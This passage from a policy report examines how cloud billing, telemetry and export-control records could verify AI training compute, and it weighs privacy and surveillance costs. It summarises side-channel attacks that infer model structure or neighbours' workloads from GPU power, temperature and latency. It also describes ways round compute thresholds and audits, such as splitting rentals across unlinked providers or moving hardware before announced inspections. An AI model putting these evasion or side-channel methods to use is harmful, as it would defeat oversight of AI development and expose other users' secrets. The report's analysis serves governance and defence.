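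The orders are also available only in criminal proceedings, and for traffic and content data the offence must usually carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. An official who merely suspects that a developer has under-reported its training compute could not use one. As in the United States, an order applies only to data the provider already has when it receives the order.

### Admitting the records in an American court

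A record can be authentic and still not be admissible. American courts generally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside court that a party offers as proof that it is true. An invoice for 10,000 chips is such a statement. Rule 803(6) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception for business records if

- someone with knowledge made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time;
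- the company kept it in the course of its regular activity, and making such records was its regular practice;
- a custodian or other qualified witness confirms this, in court or in a written certification;
- the other side does not show that the source or method was untrustworthy.

A cloud company's routine bills and inventories should be easy to admit as evidence. A summary that a developer writes after investigators contact the company would be much harder to admit. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of a train driver's statement about a crash because the railway had taken it mainly for use in litigation, not for running trains.

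Readings that a machine generates automatically often don't raise a hearsay problem, because the rules of evidence define a statement as something a person asserts. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court admitted a map marker that Google Earth had placed automatically from coordinates. The court added that a marker someone had placed and labelled by hand would have been hearsay. In a scheduler's log, the start time comes from the machine, but an engineer may have typed the job's name, and a verifier would worry that the name is false.

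The side offering machine data must still show that the data is what they say it is. Two rules in force since December 2017 let them do this with a written certification instead of calling an engineer to testify on that point. Rule 902(13) covers records from an electronic process that produces an accurate result. A provider's engineer could use it to certify how the power meters work and how the company calibrates them. Rule 902(14) covers copies of electronic data that a qualified person has verified by digital identification, usually by comparing hashes.

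The second rule makes custody much easier to prove. If the provider hashes the log when exporting it, the investigator can recompute the hash on receipt, and an expert can do so again before trial. Matching hashes show that the copy did not change in between. A written record of who held the file is still useful if the other side claims that someone swapped it before the first hash. The party using either rule must give its opponent reasonable written notice and a chance to inspect the record and the certification. The opponent can then challenge the data as hearsay, irrelevant or wrong.

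A certification alone would not be enough to support a classifier's conclusion that a job was training. That conclusion is an interpretation of the readings, so the court would probably expect an expert to defend the method under Rule 702, including its error rates. Opposing counsel could then ask how many jobs the classifier had wrongly flagged as training.

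## What the law makes providers record and report

Subpoenas and preservation orders cover only records that a company already has, so a verifier also depends on laws that make companies create records in advance. Some of these laws apply to developers, and others to intermediaries such as chip sellers and compute providers.

| Measure | Who has the duty | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
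|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department proposal of January 2024 | American clouds and their foreign resellers | Foreign customers' identities and large training runs | Never finalised |
| Commerce Department remote-access rule | Chip sellers and foreign data centres | Who owns a data centre's customers and how much capacity they get | In force |
| Chip Security Act | Set by the Commerce Department | Where exported chips are | Before Congress |
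| EU AI Act | Developers | Training compute, training time and energy use | In force |
| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 | Developers | Safety plans and incidents, for models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | California's in force, the others from 1 January 2027 |

No US or EU law now in force appears to require compute providers to report how much computing a customer's training run used, though the 2024 proposal would have.

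### The proposal to make clouds report training runs

On 19 January 2021, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which concerned foreign hackers who rent American servers. According to the law firm Steptoe, the order required the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers and keep records on them. The order also let the department restrict foreign people or countries that used American clouds for attacks.

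Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to tell the government about any model whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if the data was mainly biological sequences. Companies also had to report the location and total computing power of any cluster that could perform at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit rate.

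Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* describes a rule that BIS, the department's export-control agency, proposed on 29 January 2024 to carry out the first order and parts of the second. American cloud providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify who their foreign customers were and report any that trained a large model that could help in cyberattacks. The law firm WSGR notes that Commerce could then have blocked that customer's use of the cloud or set conditions on it.

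The report would have been unusually useful to a verifier. Within 15 days of learning about the run, the provider would have had to supply the customer's name, address and means of payment, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, and the type of accelerator. An official could have compared the estimated number of operations with the developer's own figure, although the two would not have been fully independent, because a provider that knows only the chip-hours has to guess the utilisation or ask the customer. The proposal also left out American customers, who include most of the leading developers.

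Trump rescinded Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on training runs. Order 13984 stayed in place, so Commerce could still have finished the part about identifying customers, but it seems to have dropped the whole proposal. Two years after comments closed in April 2024, Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still gave its status as "processing consultation", and another tracker, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, lists it as not enacted. A separate proposal from September 2024 to make developers and cluster owners report every quarter never took effect either.

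### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The next American rule on cloud customers came from export controls. Chinese companies could not legally buy the most advanced American chips, but they could apparently rent them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips, according to an article in the National Law Review (2026).

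BIS responded with an interim final rule, which binds companies at once but may change after public comment. It took effect on 19 November 2026, and comments close on 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Its central provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a licence when

- a company exports advanced AI chips or servers, sends them on from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country;
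- it knows, or is aware of a high probability, that they are going to a data centre that "is providing or will provide access to more than 12,000,000 'aggregate TPP'";
- the customers who get that access have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or one of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran.

TPP stands for total processing performance, a score that BIS gives each model of chip. It is the chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The 16-bit rate is half as high, so the score comes out almost the same. Aggregate TPP is the total for a group of chips. According to the National Law Review's table, the threshold is exceeded by 758 H100s, 334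 B200s, or five of NVIDIA's GB200 racks with 72 chips each.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025 and the new rule formally rescinds, would have let a customer import 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. The new threshold is less than half of that, but a company just below it can still train sizeable models. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s perform about 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a year, a quarter of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, and could match GPT-3's training compute in 12 days.

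Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's chips among their own buildings. The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centres", which share resources and balance work as a unified whole, even if only an internet connection joins them. But a Chinese developer that rents 700 H100s from each of two unrelated providers seems to stay under the threshold at both, provided that their data centres are not linked and neither has other customers of this kind. The rule has no equivalent of the pooled records that Seferis and Fist propose.

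It is also unclear whose capacity counts toward the threshold. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the threshold as access for "a" company from a restricted country, while other law firms write of "companies". Ten Chinese start-ups that each rent 100 H100s in the same data centre would exceed the threshold only if their capacity is added together. Morrison Foerster advises the industry to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up capacity.

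According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also applies if a permitted customer uses the chips to train or provide models for a company from a restricted country, such as China. There is an exception for data centres that provide such companies with computing only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS.

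The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because nobody has exported the chips in them. It therefore does not cover a Chinese company that rents 5,000 H100s in Virginia, though the abandoned 2024 proposal would have required the American cloud provider to identify the company. Section 744.24 does not exempt American companies that run data centres abroad.

### Who has to know the customers

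The new rule makes a chip seller find out about the people who rent its chips, even though it usually has no dealings with them. Under an official note to section 744.24, a seller who wants to show it lacked knowledge "will be expected to obtain and be able to provide sufficient information" about the data centre's know-your-customer checks. Those checks must establish whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls a customer, directly or indirectly.

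Suppose a server maker sells to a cloud company in Singapore, which rents the machines to a start-up in the Netherlands. If a company in Beijing owns the start-up, the cloud company should have a record of that, and the server maker should have enough information to know that the cloud company checked. If the cloud company cannot or will not provide this information, BIS presumes that the server maker knew of a forbidden use, unless the server maker resolves the doubt before shipping. The server maker therefore has a strong reason to request the information, and a cloud company that wants more chips has a strong reason to provide it.

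The seller keeps this information and gives it to BIS on request, rather than reporting it routinely. The export regulations generally require companies to keep records for five years, much longer than most cloud logs are kept by default. However, the customer checks don't require anyone to keep those logs.

If a data centre starts giving restricted customers more than the permitted capacity after the sale, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, and the company holding the chips needs a licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that suppliers who ship without a licence must warn recipients of this requirement. To comply, an operator would have to keep an up-to-date record of how much capacity each customer can use and who owns that customer.

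Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that keep serving them without one "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that the rule applies this deadline to operators that provide "significant" computing power but does not define the word, although BIS appears to mean more than 12 million TPP.

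BIS also requires customer checks for direct sales. A rule on exports to China, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, requires Chinese buyers of approved chips to screen their own users to prevent unauthorised remote access.

### Monthly reports on chips sent to five countries

The same rule created the licence requirement for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high. Suppliers to companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent can file monthly reports instead.

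Another article in the National Law Review (2026) lists what each report must contain:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents;
- the final destination and any additional end users;
- the product's name, stock code and export-control category;
- its TPP and the quantity;
- the date of the transaction.

The supplier has to file by the first business day of the following month. A verifier could use a year of these reports to check, for example, the fleet that an American cloud company declares in Malaysia, because the figures come from the company's suppliers. But the list does not include serial numbers, so the verifier could find a shortfall of 1,000 chips but not identify which ones are missing.

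Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose chips nobody has been able to count, would not qualify for this route. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce added it and six other companies in Southeast Asia to the Entity List on 23 November 2026. Others generally need a licence to supply companies on that list.

### Capacity is not consumption

None of these records contains a run's training compute. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 5,000 H100s in Malaysia for 60 days. The licence application and the customer file could show who the developer is, who owns it and that it has access to about 79 million TPP. If the developer trains one model on all the chips for the whole period at 40% utilisation, the training compute is about 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The files would be the same if it only used the chips to answer customers' questions or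 left them idle, in which case the training compute would be zero.

An older provision comes closer to measuring use. BIS now says that section 744.23, which dates from October 2023, already required a licence if a company from a restricted country was the main remote user of a data centre, using more than half of its total computing. A data centre that had a customer from a restricted country in 2024 therefore has a reason to check its old contracts and allocation records for that customer's share. WilmerHale notes that BIS wants companies that broke the rule to disclose this voluntarily. The check would produce the customer's share of the data centre's computing, not a figure for any one job.

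### Did BIS have the authority?

BIS had told the industry for years that renting out computing power was not an export. The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS reasoned that the provider does not send the customer any goods, software or technology. The customer submits a job and receives the results, while the chips stay where they are.

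The department had also supported a bill to give it this power, the Remote Access Security Act. In the House debate on 12 January 2026, printed in the Congressional Record as *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, said that physical export controls did not apply to remote access. Gabe Amo, who led for the Democrats, said that existing law did not explicitly cover it. A company that challenges the rule can quote both men and ask why BIS wanted a new law if the old one was enough. But American courts usually give little weight to what members of Congress later say about an earlier statute, so this argument would probably not decide the case.

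BIS has a fairly strong argument for requiring a licence to ship a chip to a buyer with a known forbidden use, since export controls have long depended on what the buyer plans to do with the goods. It can also defend requiring a licence for chips already abroad when their use changes, because the regulations count a change of end use as a transfer within a country. The rule's 90-day deadline is harder to justify, because a data centre that has served the same Chinese customer since 2024 is not shipping anything or changing any use. WilmerHale observes that the rule does not identify which prohibition these licences would lift.

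The claim about section 744.23 could also be challenged. The National Law Review's first article argues that BIS has effectively made a prohibition retroactive to 2023, and Morrison Foerster calls the agency's statements about past deployments contestable. If a court struck down section 744.24, sellers would lose their main legal reason to collect data centres' customer records. The licence requirement for the five countries and the monthly reports concern physical shipments and would be easier to defend.

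### Two bills before Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would settle most of the dispute by letting the Commerce Department control remote access as well as exports and transfers. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location, when the commerce secretary determines that this use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill itself imposes no record-keeping duties, but BIS could impose them under the new power.

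The House passed the bill 369 to 22, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee. It had not become law when WilmerHale wrote about it in November 2026, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. Similar language may pass in another bill. By early December, congressional leaders had approved adding three chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, includes provisions against Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad.

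The Chip Security Act, another of the three, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location of advanced AI chips sent abroad or to monitor the inventory. The Act has a good chance of becoming law because it is part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century, but neither chamber has yet voted on the final package.

A version that a House committee approved in March 2026 gave the department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), in the LessWrong post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that this version would let the department choose among several methods, including software on the chip or "periodic on-site audits". Rehman objects that owners who know when auditors are coming can move hardware beforehand, and argues that inspections should be random. Rehman claims no legal expertise,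 but random inspection matches how nuclear inspectors work. The choice of method would also affect the evidence available, since a yearly audit would leave very different records from a daily signed report from each chip.

NVIDIA may be requiring foreign clouds to install its monitoring software in anticipation of this law. For now, the duty comes from NVIDIA's terms of sale, which the company can change.

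### What developers have to document

The European Union's AI Act imposes the most direct legal duty to record training compute. Developers of general-purpose AI models must keep technical documentation that includes the computing used for training, the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption. They do not have to publish these figures but must give them to the EU's AI Office or a national regulator on request. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless the model poses systemic risk.

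The Act and the Commission's guidelines use training compute at several points:

- Above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, the Commission generally treats a model that can generate text, speech, images or video as general-purpose.
- Above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that total, or of learning that it will.
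- A company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

The last of these means that a company may need a figure for a training run it had no part in. Whoever calculates it can follow the Commission's counting method.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These developers must publish a report when they release a model, and those with annual revenue of more than $500 million must also publish a safety framework. Developers must generally report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 closely resemble SB 53, and both take effect on 1 January 2027. New York allows 72 hours to report an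 incident, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

In California, training compute determines whether the law covers a model, but developers do not have to publish or file the compute figure. The state may therefore have no figure to check if a developer concludes that its model is just below the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, is well above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but well below California's threshold. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models are also below California's threshold.

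These laws rely on AI developers to count their own training compute, although developers have the most to gain from a low total. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer who rented enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, assess whether the customer meant to do so, and keep records for seven years. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and SB 53 has no equivalent requirement.

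The EU has a similar gap. The AI Act lets the AI Office demand documents from the "provider" of a model, which in the Act means the developer, not the cloud company. If the Office doubts a declared total of 0.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, it can ask the developer for its cloud bills, but the copies would come from the company it suspects. A rule that let the Office get the bills from the cloud company would close much of that gap without creating any new records.

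A 2024 EU energy regulation requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use every year, but a yearly total is not enough to identify a two-month training run.

Malaysia may soon require data centres to disclose their GPU imports and power use. Its trade minister announced the requirement in November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), but it is not yet law. Officials could use the two figures to check whether a site draws enough power for the chips it declares, though the value of the data would depend heavily on how often operators had to report.

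## What the records reveal about customers

The laws in the last section mostly require companies to record who a customer is and how much capacity it can use. A verifier needs more records than these to reconstruct a training run, and each additional record gives its holder information that an honest customer may want to keep private.

### From the customer's name to the model's weights

This table ranks the records by how much they expose about a model, from least to most.

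| Record | What it can reveal | Who could learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and ownership | Names, payment details, parent companies | Compute provider, sometimes its chip supplier and BIS |
| Chip-hours | Scale and timing of a project | Compute provider, anyone who sees the bill |
| Telemetry | Kind of work, sometimes the model's structure | Operator, NVIDIA if the operator uses Fleet Intelligence, sometimes another customer on the same chip |
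| Network traffic | How the chips share the work, who uses a service and when | Operator, network companies |
| Code and data | The developer's methods, and any personal or licensed material in the data | Developer, anyone it lets inspect them |
| Weights | The model itself | Developer, anyone who obtains a copy |

For a journalist who rents one server under a hostile government, by contrast, the name on the account may be the most dangerous record. Providers already hold a lot of personal information. The privacy policies that Heim and colleagues examined covered government identity documents, tax numbers and cookies showing which websites a customer had visited. Providers also share some customer records with outside vendors for marketing.

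Chip-hours reveal more when combined with other facts. Suppose a rival had seen the bill for Llama 3.1 405B, knew the model's size, and assumed 40% utilisation. It could have used the two formulas given earlier to estimate that Meta trained the model on 18 trillion tokens. The true figure was 15.6 trillion. Meta published these numbers, but many developers keep them secret.

Encryption hides the contents of network traffic, but an observer can still see the timing and size of each message. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) compares how ten language models space out their replies to the same prompt. It tests whether such patterns identify the model, the category of the prompt or the task a group of AI agents is working on. Traffic analysis is a risk to people who use a model as well as to the company that trained it.

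### Inferring a model's structure from power and temperature

Other researchers have worked out some of a model's hyperparameters (the settings that define a model and its training) from the same nine chip counters that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses. Rahman and Tajdari describe these counters as "privacy-preserving" because reading them requires no access to the model's weights, training data or hyperparameters, and it is true that the counters do not record any of these directly.

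Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Energon*, used only two of the nine, power draw and temperature. They sampled both about seven times a second for two minutes while an NVIDIA A40, a data-centre GPU, ran a language model, using a tool that comes with NVIDIA's software and does not require administrator rights. Larger models drew more power and heated the chip faster. A neural network used these readings to identify which of four families a model belonged to, with 89% accuracy on average. Within the two families that had several members, it always identified the correct number of layers or attention heads, the parallel units that relate tokens to one another. Accuracy fell only slightly when other programs were also running on the GPU.

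Two more of the nine counters measure data traffic between the chip and the rest of the server. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier attack, Veiled Pathways, used this traffic to identify the language model another customer was running on the same GPU. A third counter, memory in use, gives a rough upper limit on a model's size, since a billion 16-bit weights take up 2 gigabytes.

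The term "privacy-preserving" is therefore too strong, although the experiments so far show a limited leak. Chaudhuri and colleagues tested eight published language models with at most about 3 billion weights, all running inference. The neural network also had to choose from models it had already seen, which is easier than working out the design of an unknown one. Nobody in these studies recovered the structure of a frontier model during training.

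Delays in the hardware can also reveal what a customer is running. *PAGE404* (2026) measures delays as data moves between a processor's memory and a GPU's memory, and uses them to identify, with nearly 94% accuracy, which of 25 GPU programs a neighbour was running. It also reports training a classifier to recognise 20 language models on one cloud and testing it on another company's machines. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, describes an attack in which two customers take turns on a GPU. Delays at each switch show one customer the type and order of the layers in the other's model.

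In the most extreme case, *BarraCUDA* (2023) recovered weights from neural networks running on Jetson chips, small NVIDIA processors for devices outside data centres. This would be far harder with a frontier model, because it has hundreds of billions of weights spread over many chips. But a verifier that installs very precise probes should consider that they might reveal weights. Rahman and Tajdari cite research that recovered a network's structure from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable, the same signal that Gargiulo and Kulp's probe measures.

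In most of these attacks, the attacker is another customer using the same chip. A developer training a large model normally rents whole machines, so no other customer shares its chips. But its provider can still see all the readings, and so can any verifier or monitoring service that receives them. NVIDIA, for example, develops its own language models and collects utilisation and power data through Fleet Intelligence.

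When Chaudhuri and colleagues reported their findings, NVIDIA advised switching off telemetry for sensitive uses such as confidential computing. A verifier would want it left on, because the customers it most needs to check are among the most secretive. Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest letting only administrators read the sensors, which would block a neighbour but not an operator or a verifier.

Power readings can reveal something about the people who use a model. Fu and colleagues tested a language model that keeps a compressed memory of each user's earlier conversations. They sent it repeated requests and used the whole GPU's power draw to estimate the ages of 60 invented users. Their average error was 9.6 years, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median age. The improvement is small, and the test service let the observer send requests to other users' stored sessions, which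 a real service should not allow. Still, a provider cannot assume that power readings contain no personal information.

### Trade secrets, contracts and personal data

A frontier developer's main concern about these records is that they could reveal trade secrets, such as a model's size, its data mixture and the date a new run began. American and European law protect a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a developer would want binding confidentiality terms before showing its job log to an auditor.

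Many business customers also have contracts that stop the provider from looking at their data except in narrow circumstances, according to BSA (2024), a software trade group whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and IBM. A hospital that trains a model on patients' scans could not easily use a provider that inspected its files.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about identifiable people. It would cover an engineer's user name in a job log or a copy of an owner's passport, but not normally a company's total chip-hours. Under the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, a company should collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose and keep it no longer than necessary. A verifier who wants records preserved for years in case of an accident therefore has to explain why each personal detail in them is needed.

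The largest group of customers rents servers to run shops, websites or research projects and will never train a large model. A badly designed rule would require collecting their data without improving AI oversight.

### The comments on the 2024 proposal

These interests conflicted when BIS proposed requiring American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report large training runs. BIS received 522 comments on the proposal, according to Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024).

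A common complaint was that a provider can identify its foreign customers only by checking everyone. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT 2024), a civil-liberties group, pointed out that an American driving licence would not show whether a customer is foreign, because foreign visitors can get one too. Customers might therefore have to send in a passport or a green card, and providers would probably keep copies to show auditors. CDT considered this especially risky for journalists and dissidents, and wanted the rule to require providers to destroy the documents promptly.

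i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), written for mostly small and medium-sized internet companies, warned that the definition of a cloud service was vague enough to cover blogging platforms. The group said the government should not make everyone "get a license to use the Internet". It also disputed the estimated cost of $39 and 20 minutes per check, citing a survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 on each customer review. Bank reviews are probably a poor guide to the cost of checking an ordinary cloud account, but they may be closer to what a provider would spend on a customer renting thousands of chips.

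Providers would have had to keep a foreign customer's name, payment details, internet addresses and login times for two years after the account was closed or last used. CDT called this disproportionate because it applied to all foreign customers, whatever their risk. BSA proposed a maximum of 90 days. For AI training, 90 days looks too short, since an accident could happen long after the developer closed its account. A rule could avoid much of this conflict by requiring longer retention only for customers who rent large numbers of chips.

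The most serious legal objection was that the proposed reports on training runs would conflict with the Stored Communications Act, the law behind the preservation requests described earlier. The Act generally forbids a cloud company to give customer records to the government without a subpoena, court order or warrant. The reports would have given the government the same kinds of records without any of these. CDT, BSA and the Global Network Initiative (GNI, 2024) all raised the conflict, and BSA added that details of the training might require a court order or even a warrant. The Act lets providers give records other than the contents of communications to people outside government, so an independent auditor might receive a customer's bill that a federal agency would need legal process to obtain.

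Amazon Web Services also said that the rule could drive customers to foreign providers (Friedman, 2024, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*). Microsoft asked for "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" to be removed (Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*). Eleven trade associations said in a joint letter that providers did not readily have some of the information they would have to report, such as a customer's training practices (CCIA, 2024).

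Cloud companies have a commercial interest in fewer rules, but CDT and GNI do not sell computing and reached similar conclusions about privacy. The industry's argument that identity checks would not work is weaker for AI training. Several commenters cited a presidential advisory committee's conclusion that these checks were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign hackers. A hacker needs only a cheap server and a stolen identity, whereas a customer who wants 10,000 accelerators has to negotiate a contract and pay a very large bill. BSA itself accepted that identity checks could play an important role if they focused on the most capable models, and suggested a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

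### The surveillance objection

A broader objection is that limits on AI training would require more surveillance than a free society should accept. The strongest version of this argument is that a single hidden cluster can defeat a ban on large training runs, so a verifier always has a reason to ask for wider coverage, even if no one starts with bad intentions.

If algorithms keep becoming six times more efficient each year, a capability that takes 32,500 H100s and 90 days today would take about 25 H100s in four years, or about three servers, which a university department or a small company could own. A system designed for a dozen AI companies might then have to cover many thousands of organisations. It would record who used computing, when, and for what kind of work, and a later government could use those records for purposes unrelated to AI. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications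 Industry Association* (2024) warned that other governments might copy the American identity rules to target dissidents, journalists and human-rights workers.

Scott Alexander replied to a version of this objection in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, published on Astral Codex Ten in July 2026. Critics had called Plan A a "global panopticon". The plan proposes that the United States and China regulate AI jointly. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections. Data centres that train models would also publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and prove that they were running the code they claimed to be running.

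Alexander compares this to American rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax. The factories and pharmacies that handle them also have to register and submit to inspections. Those rules annoy doctors and patients and sometimes contribute to shortages, but in Alexander's view they have not made the country a surveillance state. Regulating AI chips should be easier, because fewer factories make them and the companies involved are larger. Ordinary people would not need a licence for a laptop or phone. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all such devices in the world.

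The comparison is convincing for factories and large data centres, which already deal with many kinds of inspectors, but it is less reassuring for cloud customers. Alexander notes that pharmacies must enter each sale of a controlled drug in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. A person who rents chips is in roughly the same position as the patient whose name goes into that database.

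Alexander also concedes that the plan would restrict freedom, including by banning the training of new open-weight models. If production of consumer devices grew to about twice today's level, governments might have to tax them or redesign their chips so that they could not train AI. The system's reach therefore depends on where governments set the threshold and how often they lower it. Alexander's answer seems right at today's thresholds, but if governments kept lowering the threshold as algorithms improved, the system would eventually cover the small organisations that the objection is about.

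### Secrecy between rival states

The records could expose governments' secrets, including military ones. An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a publication on defence and security, considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare all training runs above a certain size. A joint secretariat would compare records of chip use with inventories and ask for access to a site if something looked wrong.

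To check a declared training run, the secretariat might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The same facts could show how quickly a country can assemble computing power in an emergency, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. Reporting only totals would reveal less, but a series of totals could still show how often a laboratory starts new experiments, and patterns of outages could show how reliable a country's computing is. An adversary could combine the reported data with satellite images and job advertisements, or store it until better AI systems can extract more from it.

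The article's main claim is that these problems make one another worse. More detailed monitoring gives each side more assurance but exposes more secrets. If the two sides restrict the monitoring, some uncertainty remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement can cite that uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks. Better AI makes it easier both to detect violations and to draw other conclusions from the same data.

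Something similar happened in 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and on-site inspections could be used for spying. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, but the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

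The article proposes that monitoring be "filterable", meaning that the inspected country can check what the other side collected, kept and disclosed. It concedes that whether this is possible against a determined state is still conjecture. The trade-off is probably milder within one country, where courts can punish an auditor who leaks a company's secrets, than between rival countries, where no court could undo what a government had learned from its inspectors.

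### Ways to reveal less

The simplest way to protect customers is a size threshold, which excludes most of them. Even the low limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP that Seferis and Fist propose for spotting parts of a split training run equals about 700,000 H100-hours at 40% utilisation, or 975 chips running for a month. Providers can apply such a limit using their existing billing records. But the verifier learns nothing about smaller jobs, and may miss a developer that spreads its work over unlinked accounts.

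Aggregate reporting hides individual jobs by adding them up. A company might report only its total chip-hours for each kind of work, as Dean and Larsen suggest. The verifier then cannot tell whether any particular job has the wrong label, unless an auditor tests a sample. If one customer accounts for most of a provider's business, totals protect that customer poorly, because the provider's total is close to the customer's own. A monthly total reveals much less about when a run started than a daily one, but the verifier also learns of a violation later.

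Verifiers could also collect less telemetry, since Gargiulo and Kulp's probe worked almost as well with far fewer readings. A provider could go further and run a classifier itself, report only the result and delete the readings. But then nobody could recheck old jobs with a classifier retrained to recognise newer disguises.

Tiered access limits how much of the records each person sees. A regulator might receive totals, an auditor might read the job log under a confidentiality agreement, and an inspector might see raw telemetry only after an alarm. People with less access then have to trust those with more, as readers of METR's redacted review of Anthropic had to.

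Leaving the records with the provider until someone makes a lawful request avoids a central government database and fits the Stored Communications Act. This suits investigations after an accident but is a poor way to discover hidden training, because nobody looks at the records until there is a reason for suspicion. The provider's store of records can also attract thieves. BSA suggested instead that foreign customers report their own large runs to the government and that the provider only check that they have done so. The provider would learn very little, but the reported figure would again come from the developer.

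The two sides could check code, data and weights inside a facility they both trust, like the isolated cluster that Shavit proposes. The developer would have to put its most valuable secrets in one place it does not fully control, so a single breach could expose them all. The two sides would also have to agree on the hardware, which may be difficult for rival states.

Cryptographic proofs could reveal the least about customers, but they still take far too much computing to use for full training runs. Confidential computing is more practical but can leak information despite the encryption. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) describes attacks that work on encrypted data because they need only the memory addresses a chip requests.

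## How record-keeping can be attacked or abused

Spies and thieves would value a complete account of who trains what and where, and confidentiality rules won't stop them because those rules bind only the people who are allowed to see the records. The tools that collect the records also create risks, because they run on every server and whoever controls them gains some power over those machines.

### Log stores as targets

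The most sensitive records take up little space. At 100 bytes per chip, a list of 100,000 chips with their serial numbers, locations and current customers comes to 10 megabytes, small enough to email. A foreign intelligence service could use the list to find the largest clusters and see which developers depend on them. A central registry saves a thief, as it does a verifier, from having to collect the records from dozens of providers.

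Some providers already protect such records badly. Between April and July 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis tested 25 companies that rent out accelerators. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports that at one provider, a single key gave access to every customer's logs and readings. The provider had separated its customers on the monitoring dashboard but not in the underlying database. The testers could see how busy the chips were, what customers had named their projects and how many requests their models were handling. The customers included banks, AI research institutions and a national intelligence agency.

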